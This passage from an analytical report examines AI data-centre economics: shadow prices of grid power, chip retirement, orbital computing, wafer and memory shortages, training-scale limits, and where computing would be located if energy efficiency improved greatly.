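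Interest rates affect costs more than electricity prices do. Raising the rate on $30 billion of equipment with a five-year life from 7% to 12% adds about $1 billion a year, well over the whole electricity bill. The biggest buyers may soon depend more on lenders. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. A later Epoch AI case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

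The largest cost the model omits is that of delay, because it assumes that the data centre has power as soon as its servers arrive. If the servers wait six months for a connection, the owner loses nearly $4 billion in fixed costs, as much as the site would spend on electricity in almost seven years.

### The shadow price of power

When an ordinary good is scarce, its price rises until some buyers give up. Grid connections mostly don't work that way. Utilities charge regulated rates and developers queue, so the price on the bill says little about how much another gigawatt is worth to them. Economists call that worth the shadow price, the extra profit a company would make with one more unit of a rationed input. For a company that can buy chips but not power, it is

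**shadow price of power = revenue per gigawatt-year − all costs per gigawatt-year**

The costs include electricity. Estimates of the revenue come mainly from SemiAnalysis and have risen quickly. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) put it at $10 billion to $12 billion a year for a company that rents out AI chips. By August 2026, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reported prices of up to $50 billion for large clusters available at short notice. It also estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn over $100 billion per gigawatt-year by selling access to their models.

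The table below subtracts Epoch AI's cost of $8.5 billion from each figure and divides the result by 7.1 TWh.

| Use of the gigawatt | Revenue per year | Shadow price per year | Shadow price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting out chips, late 2025 | $11 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.35 |
| Renting out a large cluster at short notice, 2026 | $50 billion | $41.5 billion | $5.90 |
| Selling access to a leading model, 2026 | $100 billion | $91.5 billion | $12.90 |

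Even the lowest shadow price is about four times the price of the electricity. The highest is unrealistic for a whole company because it comes from a simulation in which every chip serves paying customers, and AI developers also need chips for training and free users. The $50 billion price covers chips and a finished building as well as power, so part of the premium may reflect a shortage of chips or buildings rather than power. The premium also may not last, since SpaceX's customers can cancel at 90 days' notice, while a power station runs for decades.

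If electricity became free but power connections stayed rationed, companies would sell the same amount of computing as before, so there would be no reason for its market price to fall. The 7% saving, worth $590 million a year per gigawatt, would go to whoever already had a connection, and customers would benefit only as new capacity came online.

A high shadow price also explains why developers pay so much for power they can get quickly. Pandey and colleagues put the cost of fuel cells at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, compared with $1,700 to $2,000 for turbines based on jet engines. The difference is about $1.7 billion per gigawatt, which is less than a company earns in two months from renting out a gigawatt of chips. If the fuel cells arrive two months sooner, the extra revenue covers their higher price.

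*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models the costs of this trade-off. It simulates data centres across the continental United States powered by the grid, an isolated gas plant, or one of two designs for solar panels with batteries. One solar design distributes alternating current (AC) and the other distributes direct current (DC), which avoids some conversion losses. The modelled cost of each kilowatt-hour combines its lifetime cost with the value of the computing lost while the power supply was under construction.

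The DC design's power was 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 18%, cheaper than the AC design's, which implies that it still cost around 41 cents, five times the price in Epoch AI's model. The DC design was rarely the cheapest option by ordinary accounting, but when Newkirk and colleagues included the lost computing, it became the cheapest in 85% of locations, or in 55% if gas plants could be built faster. In Epoch AI's model, paying 41 cents would raise the data centre's total cost by about 27%, which a company could easily recover if it would otherwise wait years for a grid connection.

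*Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) proposes pricing computing from the shadow prices of whatever is scarce at the time, including grid capacity. A customer could then see which requirement, such as a tight deadline, was making a job expensive, and relax it.

### When to retire old chips

Energy matters more once a company has paid for its chips. The purchase price is then a sunk cost, so it makes sense to keep a chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Newkirk and colleagues call electricity a data centre's primary operating cost.

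In one model, a server with eight H100s draws an average of 7.3 kilowatts. With a PUE of 1.14, that is about 1.04 kilowatts per chip, or 9 cents an hour at Epoch AI's electricity price. Suppose the chip rents for $2.40 an hour, maintenance, staff and space cost another 9 cents an hour, and the rent falls by a third each year to match improvements in the performance per dollar of new chips. The rent would fall to the running cost of 18 cents after 6.6 years. Free electricity would cut the running cost to 9 cents and keep the chip worth running for 8.2 years.

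This extension disappears if power is rationed, because an old chip then takes up capacity that a newer one could use more profitably. Its owner should therefore count the shadow price as a running cost. The table uses the lowest shadow price above, 35 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Power supply | Electricity price per kWh | Shadow price per kWh | Running cost per chip-hour | Years until retirement |
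|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Free | None | 9 cents | 8.2 |
| Plentiful | 8 cents | None | 18 cents | 6.6 |
| Rationed | 8 cents | 35 cents | 54 cents | 3.7 |
| Rationed | Free | 44 cents | 54 cents | 3.7 |

Making electricity free doesn't change the retirement date in the rationed case, because the shadow price rises by as much as the bill falls. A grid connection with spare capacity would keep the chip in use about three years longer, even at the full electricity price.

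The assumption about rents is the weakest part of this calculation. According to Epoch AI, the purchase price of an H100 fell only from about $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, even though better chips had come out by then. If computing stays scarce, rents will also fall more slowly and owners will keep old chips for longer.

### The electricity floor

However cheap chips and buildings became, no company would keep selling computation for less than the cost of its electricity. In Epoch AI's model, this minimum price is about a fourteenth of the present total cost.

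OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". The prediction depends on robots eventually building chip factories, data centres and more robots.

Present trends lead there very slowly, because chips are becoming more energy-efficient almost as fast as they are becoming cheaper. If "near" means that electricity makes up half the cost, all other costs would have to fall by a factor of 13 relative to the cost of energy. Performance per dollar grows by 49% a year and performance per joule by about 40%, so the chip cost of a computation falls by only about 6% a year relative to its energy cost. At that rate, electricity would reach half the total in roughly 40 years, or in about 25 if efficiency grew by 34% a year, the rate for leading supercomputers.

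Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar is wide, from 36% to 66% a year. At the lower end, energy's share of the cost would shrink instead of growing if energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year.

Automation could break the trend, but it should also make solar panels, power stations and transmission lines cheaper. Altman's prediction therefore requires automation to cut the cost of chips much more than the cost of electricity. This is possible because a chip contains little material and its price includes a lot of profit. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Google pays manufacturers for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

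Even if costs fall to their floor, prices may stay higher. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume that it costs about $12 billion to rent a gigawatt of chips, which could earn a leading AI developer over $100 billion. By that estimate, customers pay at least eight times the cost of the computing and around 170 times the cost of the electricity. Competition would have to remove most of that margin before prices came near the floor.

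### "Too cheap to meter"

Altman also writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", borrowing a phrase from the early nuclear industry. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter".

The nuclear industry later argued that Strauss had meant fusion, on which the commission was doing secret research. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, finds no evidence of this in his papers. A few days after the speech, a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion a very long-range prospect.

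The electricity industry saw the problem with the idea of free electricity straight away. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were cheap, customers would still have to pay for reactors, power lines and staff. Nuclear power also grew far less than planners expected. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an official forecast put American nuclear capacity at 1,200 GW by 2000, but the actual figure was 98 GW.

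Free electricity would affect the cost of computing much as free fuel affects the cost of electricity. In both cases, one input becomes free, but the equipment that uses it still costs money.

Strauss can be read more generously, since "too cheap to meter" doesn't mean free, as the Atlantic Council points out. New York did not meter household water at the time, and Strauss himself made the comparison. Basic chatbots already meet that standard, since the electricity for a typical query costs about 0.003 cents and companies let people use them without paying. Long agent tasks don't meet it, since the coding task that took 830 Wh on a single-user machine would cost about 8 cents in electricity and much more in chip time. Altman has since said that people will buy intelligence from OpenAI "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*.

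### Waiting for free hours

Electricity is already free at some times and places. On a sunny or windy day, a grid can have more power than its customers want or its lines can carry. The wholesale price can then fall below zero, because some generators would rather pay to keep running than lose a per-unit subsidy or face an expensive restart. Grid operators also order wind and solar farms to cut their output. The main Texas grid discarded more than 8 TWh this way in 2024, according to the blogger mariohsouto (2026). That is slightly more than Epoch AI's model data centre uses in a year, but the surplus was intermittent, and a data centre needs constant power to recover the cost of its chips.

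A data centre that runs only in free hours has to spread its fixed costs over less computing:

**cost of a full year's computing = fixed costs ÷ share of hours running + energy cost**

With continuous power, the total cost is $8.5 billion, of which $7.9 billion is fixed costs and $0.6 billion is electricity. If the site runs for only six hours a day, a duty cycle of 25%, it needs four times as many chips and buildings to do the same work. Its fixed costs rise to about $32 billion, while free electricity saves only $0.6 billion. To break even, the operator would need the grid to pay it about $3.26 for every kilowatt-hour it used. At ordinary negative prices, it would receive a few cents.

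A site that runs only on free power breaks even when the share of time it sits idle equals energy's share of the total cost. If energy is 7% of the cost, waiting for free power is worthwhile only if the site is idle less than 7% of the time, or about 26 days a year. A site can sit idle longer if its chips are old and already paid for. In the H100 example, energy is about half of the running cost of such chips, so a site full of them could break even on power that was free for about half the hours in the year.

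Most data centres would do better to run all the time and treat cheap hours as a small bonus. If electricity were free for a quarter of the year, the model site would save about $150 million, or 1.7% of its total cost. The site's own demand could reduce that saving, because an extra gigawatt on a local grid uses up much of the surplus electricity. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) examines how data centres change electricity prices when they move work to cheap times and places.

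### Solar power in orbit

Satellites in a sun-synchronous orbit that follows the line between day and night can get free solar power almost continuously, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. Google's Project Suncatcher has proposed launches as early as 2027, and SpaceX has applied to launch a million satellites with 100 GW of AI computing, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). That is 100 kW per satellite, a little less than one modern rack of AI servers uses.

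Sunlight in space is free, but the computers that use it must be launched. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) estimates, from a claim by Elon Musk, that 1 GW of computing would weigh 10,000 tons. Launching it would cost $2 billion at $200 per kilogram, the price SpaceX's Starship rocket is supposed to reach. The paper calls this modest next to the capital cost of a data centre on Earth.

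Spread over the life of the servers at Epoch AI's rate of 24 cents per dollar each year, the $2 billion launch cost comes to $480 million a year, about four-fifths of what electricity for the same gigawatt would cost on the ground. At $1,000 per kilogram, the launch would cost four times as much as the electricity. Google's design study, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025), claims only that at about $200 per kilogram the yearly cost per unit of power could be roughly comparable to spending on Earth.

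Some arguments for putting data centres in orbit assume that electricity makes up a much larger share of costs. *When to compute in space* (2025) repeats a claim that electricity accounts for 40% to 60% of a data centre's annual expenses, or up to $5 million to $10 million a year for the largest operators. At Epoch AI's price, that would buy enough electricity for a site averaging only 7 to 14 megawatts. The percentage may be reasonable for operating expenses, but not for total costs that include AI chips.

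Putting data centres in orbit would avoid the wait for a grid connection, so its value depends mainly on the shadow price of power. If launches could add a gigawatt years before the grid could, the computing might easily be worth more than the rockets cost. The satellites would still have to shed their heat without air or water. A radiator at 27°C gives off roughly 0.8 kilowatts per square metre of panel, counting both sides, so 1 GW would need over a square kilometre of radiators as well as about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels.

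Server failures are a larger financial risk. Technicians can replace a failed server on the ground, but probably not in orbit, where radiation also damages electronics. In Epoch AI's model, shortening the servers' life to three years adds about $4.5 billion a year to costs, more than seven times what moving to orbit would save on electricity.

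## Which constraint binds after a large efficiency gain

A company short of power would pay far more for another megawatt than the electricity costs. Better efficiency helps such a company as much as extra megawatts would, but only until it runs short of something else, most likely chips.

### Power and chips in one model

The simplest way to see this is a model with two inputs:

**usable computation per second = the smaller of (power × efficiency) and (chips × speed)**

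Power here is what reaches the computing equipment, and speed is the number of FLOP per second that each chip achieves.

Suppose a company owns 125,000 chips that each need 1 kilowatt, including their share of servers and networking, and that its site can supply 100 MW. It can run 100,000 chips, and the other 25,000 sit idle. If engineers cut each chip's power use to 0.8 kilowatts without slowing it down, all 125,000 can run and output rises by 25%. Further efficiency gains would not raise output, because every chip would already be running. At 0.1 kilowatts per chip, the company would use only 12.5 MW and would have no use for the remaining 87.5 MW until it could buy more chips.

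In general, if a fraction d of the chips lacks power, unlimited efficiency multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − d). Output rises by about 5% if 5% of the chips are idle, and doubles if half are. These figures are a little high, because a sensible operator would run all its chips slightly slower at a lower voltage instead of idling some. Each operation takes less energy at a lower voltage, so a power shortage that would otherwise idle 20% of the chips would reduce output by less than 20%.

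Before the efficiency gain, another megawatt is worth a great deal to the company and another chip is worth nothing. Afterwards the reverse is true, so chip makers could raise their prices and take some of the profit that used to come from scarce grid connections.

### Software gains and hardware gains

Customers buy finished tasks, not FLOP, so the model needs one more step:

**tasks per second = usable computation per second ÷ FLOP per task**

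Software that halves the FLOP per task doubles the number of tasks companies can run, whether power or chips are scarce. It also works on chips they already own.

Hardware that improves only energy efficiency relaxes only the power limit in the model. The new chips would first have to be manufactured, and they would compete with the old ones for factory space. A design that saves energy by running slowly, as adiabatic logic does, would make a chip shortage worse. Ordinary new chips relax the limits on both power and chip supply, since they are faster as well as more efficient.

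New hardware can spread quickly while the industry is growing this fast. If installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up 60% of it (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5). But even if every chip sold from tomorrow used no power, the chips already installed would still draw as much as they do today. Total demand would stop growing, but it would not fall until owners retired those chips.

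### The years that a one-off gain buys

If power demand would otherwise double every year, a tenfold efficiency gain delays its return to the old level by about 3.3 years, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. Each further factor of ten buys as long again. For other rates of growth,

**years bought = log(efficiency gain) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of power demand)**

| Growth in computation per year | Ordinary growth in efficiency per year | Growth in power per year | Years from a 10× gain | From 100× | From 1,000× |
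|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.4× | 1.8× | 4.0 | 7.9 | 11.9 |
| 2.8× | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 4× | 1.4× | 2.9× | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 6× | 1.4× | 4.3× | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 2.8× | None | 2.8× | 2.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |

A large gain would probably make computation grow faster, so it would relieve the energy constraint for less time than the 2.8-fold row suggests. Companies that had been waiting for power could install chips as soon as they arrived, and some projects that had been too slow to connect would become worth building. Sixfold growth is plausible, since sales of AI computing power grew at about that rate in 2023.

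Ordinary progress might also slow after the gain. Conventional chips may be able to improve in efficiency by only a factor of 10 to 200 before they reach the limits of CMOS, and a sudden hundredfold gain within CMOS would use up most of that. The last row shows the effect if efficiency then stopped improving.

If chips are the scarce input instead, computation can't grow faster than chip supply, and power stays plentiful for longer. The 2.5-fold row is closest to this case.

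### Shortages of wafers and memory in 2026

In March 2026 chips were the tighter limit, according to Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026). They wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, that after earlier shortages of chip packaging and data centre power, the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase".

One shortage is of wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Phones and personal computers used most of them until Nvidia, Google and Amazon began moving their AI chips to the process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60% of the output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They expected TSMC to run its lines at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

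They also calculated that if TSMC diverted a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, provided enough memory and packaging were available. Even if each chip used only the 1,200 watts of a Blackwell chip, they would need about 2 GW, including servers, cooling and electrical losses. Relieving the chip shortage would therefore put more pressure on the power supply.

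The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside an AI chip to feed it data. Each bit takes up about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, and nearly four times as much in the newest generation. AI chips also need more of it each year. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, is due to have about four times as much as Rubin. Memory makers would normally switch production to high-bandwidth memory if it were more profitable, but Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable.

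The IEA expects the memory shortage to last through at least the end of 2027. A chip that used less electricity would still need the memory, so energy efficiency does not ease the shortage. Storing a model's weights in fewer bits helps because the model then takes up less memory.

Chip supply is still growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's older estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it covers all the chips in use and includes the surge of 2023 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling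 every 7 months*).

Slower sales growth can result from either a shortage or weak demand, so prices are better evidence of a shortage. Chiam and colleagues reported that rental prices were still rising for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old, and that every small cluster they asked about was already taken.

Chips and power are probably both scarce, because companies order them for roughly the same dates and try not to have much of either to spare. SemiAnalysis estimated in June that spare firm capacity on American grids was close to zero. The tighter limit can differ between companies, since one may have chips it can't power while another has a finished site but no allocation from TSMC. For the industry as a whole, chips and memory were probably the tighter limit in 2026, with power close behind and perhaps tighter in parts of the United States in 2027. If so, a sudden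 gain in energy efficiency would have raised total output only modestly.

### Clean rooms and lithography machines

TSMC can't quickly add 3-nanometre capacity because it has run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls in which chips are made, and must build more before it can install any machines. Chiam and colleagues expected supply to fall short for two years. Memory makers have the same problem. TSMC was slow to respond to the AI boom, which began in late 2022. Its capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025.

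The supply of lithography machines also limits chip production. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet lithography to print their smallest features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines. Packaging is easier to expand, and TSMC's customers can also use Intel, Amkor or the Taiwanese company ASE for that step.

AI companies have so far obtained many of their wafers by outbidding phone makers, which can't go on for long. Raising their share of a process's output from 60% to 86% gives them 1.4 times as many wafers, but taking all the rest gives them only 1.16 times as many again. After that, wafer supply for AI can grow only as fast as factories expand. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* projected that production of the most advanced wafers would grow 5% to 20% a year.

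If chip speed also kept growing 1.6-fold a year, new computing power would grow only 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold. With ordinary efficiency gains of 40% a year, the power needed to run it would grow by just 20% to 37% a year. A lasting wafer shortage could therefore ease the energy constraint without any breakthrough in efficiency. This estimate is rough, partly because TSMC is now spending record amounts on expansion and AI companies could again outbid phone makers, this time for its newer 2-nanometre process.

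### Money and customers

The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The agency considers data centre investment too large for the companies to fund from their own balance sheets.

Spending also provides a check on power demand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that watts per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, so power should grow about as fast as spending on chips. A 75% rise in spending is close to the 79% rise in power implied by 2.5-fold growth in computation and 1.4-fold growth in efficiency. The match is partly luck, since the spending figure also includes buildings and ordinary servers.

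An energy breakthrough would reduce more than the electricity bill, because chips that used little power would also need less cooling and electrical equipment. But computing hardware makes up about three-quarters of the yearly cost of hardware, buildings and electricity. Even if the other quarter disappeared, this money would buy at most a third more computing.

Demand would become the limit if companies could no longer sell extra computation for more than it cost. There was little sign of that in 2026. The IEA reports that the major model providers' revenue grew fivefold in a year, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February, and Chiam and colleagues think it would have added more with more computing power.

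A software gain could change the binding constraint more easily than a hardware efficiency gain could. If software suddenly became a hundred times more efficient, existing chips could do a hundred times as many tasks, perhaps more than customers wanted at first. Chips and power would then both be plentiful until people found new uses for them.

A single company can also grow faster than the world's total AI computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of that total in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so they could expand for some time by outbidding other users. The largest sites also seem to be outgrowing the total. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than total chip sales.

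### Epoch AI's forecast from 2024

The supply of data and the time chips take to communicate also limit training. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of these limits would allow by 2030, and did the same for power and chip supply.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1–5 GW |
| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2–45 GW |
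| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20–400 million H100 equivalents |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Runs of up to nine months |

The researchers concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, which would continue the trend of training compute growing fourfold a year. They thought power was likely to run short first, followed by chips.

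"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" bases its estimate of the power needed for a 2030 training run on Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 MW. The 2030 run would take 5,000 times as much computation. The estimate assumes that hardware will become four times as efficient, that 8-bit arithmetic will double that efficiency, and that runs will last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed 24-fold. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

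The table also shows that training could use only a small part of a very large efficiency gain. A tenfold gain would raise both power limits tenfold, to 10²⁹–3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at one site and 2 × 10²⁹–2 × 10³¹ across many. Chips would then be the tighter limit for a company that could train across many sites, so another tenfold gain would hardly increase the size of the largest run.

Two years later, the power estimate looks too low. The central forecast was about 30 GW for American AI data centres in 2030, but AI was already using about that much capacity worldwide by the end of 2025. The estimate was based on utilities' growth plans and by design left out any special effort by AI companies to build more.

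The forecasters underestimated how much wafer supply would limit chip production. Two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre process in 2024, so they expected packaging and memory to be the limits instead. They mentioned that AI chips might come to dominate TSMC's best processes, but left this out of the main forecast. They were right about memory and about growth in the number of chips. They expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, and the growth implied by a 2.5-fold increase in computing power with chips 1.6 times as fast is within that range, at about 56%.

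Well into 2025, some researchers still expected power to run short before chips. In April, Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need two million chips and $200 billion. They thought companies could probably get both but might not find enough power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. In a later report, *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI still considered growth to 2030 feasible, and listed a shift in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might change.

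### Training data

The largest known training datasets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, while Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web held about 500 trillion. Developers usually get the best results by increasing a model's size and its data in proportion. With 30 times as much data, they would therefore train a model 30 times as large, which would take 900 times as much computation. Epoch AI estimated that text alone would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video could roughly double the available data.

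Developers can also generate training data with existing models, which works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI tentatively estimated that this would double the computation needed to train a model. If that is right, cheaper computation would relax the data limit too, although models trained too heavily on AI-generated data can get worse.

There is no clear sign yet that data is running out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of each year's public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given result 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the computation used to train a leading model, so the proportions could be quite different at full scale.

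OpenAI measured how well its models, which are much larger, predicted a fixed sample of its own code before their later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A general shortage of useful data would make such an acceleration unlikely. However, the measurements cover only one company and one kind of text, and generated data should work best for code.

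### Communication delays

Training also has a speed limit. A model has to finish learning from one batch of text before starting the next, and within each batch the data passes through the model's layers in order. More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, adding more text to a batch improves the model very little.

Epoch AI estimated that each layer needs at least eight matrix multiplications in sequence, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Each takes at least 13.7 microseconds, including communication between chips in the same server, so a layer takes at least about 110 microseconds per batch. Using 120 microseconds, Epoch AI calculated that the largest possible nine-month run would train a model with 700 trillion weights on about 14 quadrillion tokens, using 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. At 60 million tokens per batch, the run would need about 230 million batches.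 That leaves a tenth of a second per batch, enough time for about 850 layers.

Communication between servers is slower, which could increase the time per layer to 400 microseconds and lower the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger servers, better network layouts or larger batches could raise the limit again.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is 15 times the size of the training run it expected in 2030, a gap that would take about two years to close if training runs kept growing fourfold a year. Energy efficiency doesn't shorten these delays. Chips that saved energy by running slowly would lengthen them, so such chips would suit the many separate requests of inference better than the largest training runs.

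### Better algorithms as a way round the limits

These limits would matter less if developers could keep improving models without much more computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that recent gains in capabilities have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If training runs had kept growing fourfold a year from Llama 3.1 in 2024, a leading model in mid-2026 would have taken about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

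A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" leaves open the possibility that the strongest models used more. Even so, the disclosure is good evidence that a given level of capability now takes much less computation. The record of three older models is also good evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Later training, mostly reinforcement learning, caused the difference, though that takes computation too.

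Computation still seems important, and Kaplan doesn't claim otherwise. A final training run is only part of the computing a developer needs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that AI's power use was split roughly equally among training, experiments and serving users. Anthropic's spending on computing reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year. Much of that pays for serving customers. Better algorithms reduce the cost of each task, but the number of tasks keeps growing.

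Algorithms and computation are also difficult to separate because some new methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method saves 10% in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient, so without the growth in computation it would have seemed barely worth using.

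Finding better algorithms takes computation as well, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

**software progress ∝ (research labour)⁰·⁵⁵ × (research computation)⁰·⁴⁵**

The exponents are assumptions, but they allow a rough estimate for the company with 20% of its chips unpowered. If an efficiency gain let the company run all its chips, and it used 25% more computation for research with the same labour, its software would improve about 11% faster. Ten times as much research computation would make progress 2.8 times as fast, but the company would need many more chips.

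## Location, environment and government oversight

If AI computation needed very little energy, companies could put it almost anywhere, and large computing sites would pollute less and be harder to spot. Nobody has observed such a world, so claims about it are inferences. Some are supported by measurements or simple arithmetic. Others are plausible because they extend what companies and governments already do. The rest are speculative because they depend on technology or politics that could easily turn out differently.

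### Where the computing would go

Most countries now generate too little power to host AI on a large scale. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares 30 GW, the top of its range for American AI data centres in late 2027, with the average power generated in several countries. That is about 5% of generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Hardware 100 times as efficient would do the same work with 300 MW, less than 1% of Britain's generation. This supports the inference that electricity would no longer stop rich countries from hosting AI, though they would still have to buy the chips.

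Few uses of AI would need a data centre close to users, though driverless cars and video games are among the exceptions. A signal travels from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may need ten seconds to write a thousand-word reply. Still, CSIS reports that Northern Virginia's data centre industry keeps growing despite long waits for power, partly because of the area's fibre-optic networks and fast connections. Companies have put training sites, which don't serve users, in states such as Louisiana and Mississippi.

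Law and capital might then have more influence on where companies build. Tax breaks already influence these decisions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. Safety could matter more too, since the IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

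A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would remove one of the main attractions of energy-rich states such as those of the Gulf. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told the newsletter Faster, Please! that the United States should sell AI chips to partners with plenty of spare energy, including some in the Gulf. Abu Dhabi plans a 5 GW campus covering ten square miles. After such a gain, the same computing would need only 50 MW, which many cities could supply. But Van de Graaf writes that developers chose Abu Dhabi partly to shorten network delays to both Asia and Europe, and the Gulf states would still have their location and their money. Their advantage could plausibly shrink, but the idea that it would disappear is speculative.

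China's advantage in electricity would probably shrink as well. Efficient hardware helps most where power is scarcer than chips, but China is shorter of chips than of power. Fedasiuk estimates that the American-led industry makes about 20 times as much computing hardware as China's, a lead that could fall to eightfold by 2028. If both countries got the same energy-saving chips, American companies waiting for grid connections would probably gain more. A speculative exception is that some energy-saving designs may not need the newest factories. Vaire made its reversible test chip with a 22-nanometre process, so a similar design might let China produce useful chips without the most advanced lithography machines.

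Small language models already run on phones, but running a leading model on one is speculative. A phone battery holds about 15 watt-hours, enough for some 60 replies at the 0.24 watt-hours that Google reports for its median prompt. But a phone serves only one user, and if it needed 63 times as much energy per token as a shared machine, as the single-user coding agent did, a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency would allow only about 100 replies per charge. Memory is a bigger obstacle. A model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 gigabytes, while most phones have less than 20 gigabytes of working memory.

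Robots have more room for memory and would plausibly benefit more. A robot with a 2-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 700-watt chip for less than three hours, even if it never moved. At 7 watts, the chip could run for 12 days.

### Emissions, materials and land

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA expects their emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of the electricity sector's emissions that year. It is reasonable to infer that more efficient hardware would cut operating emissions per unit of work, since the same work would burn less fuel. Total emissions would also depend on how much demand for that work grew.

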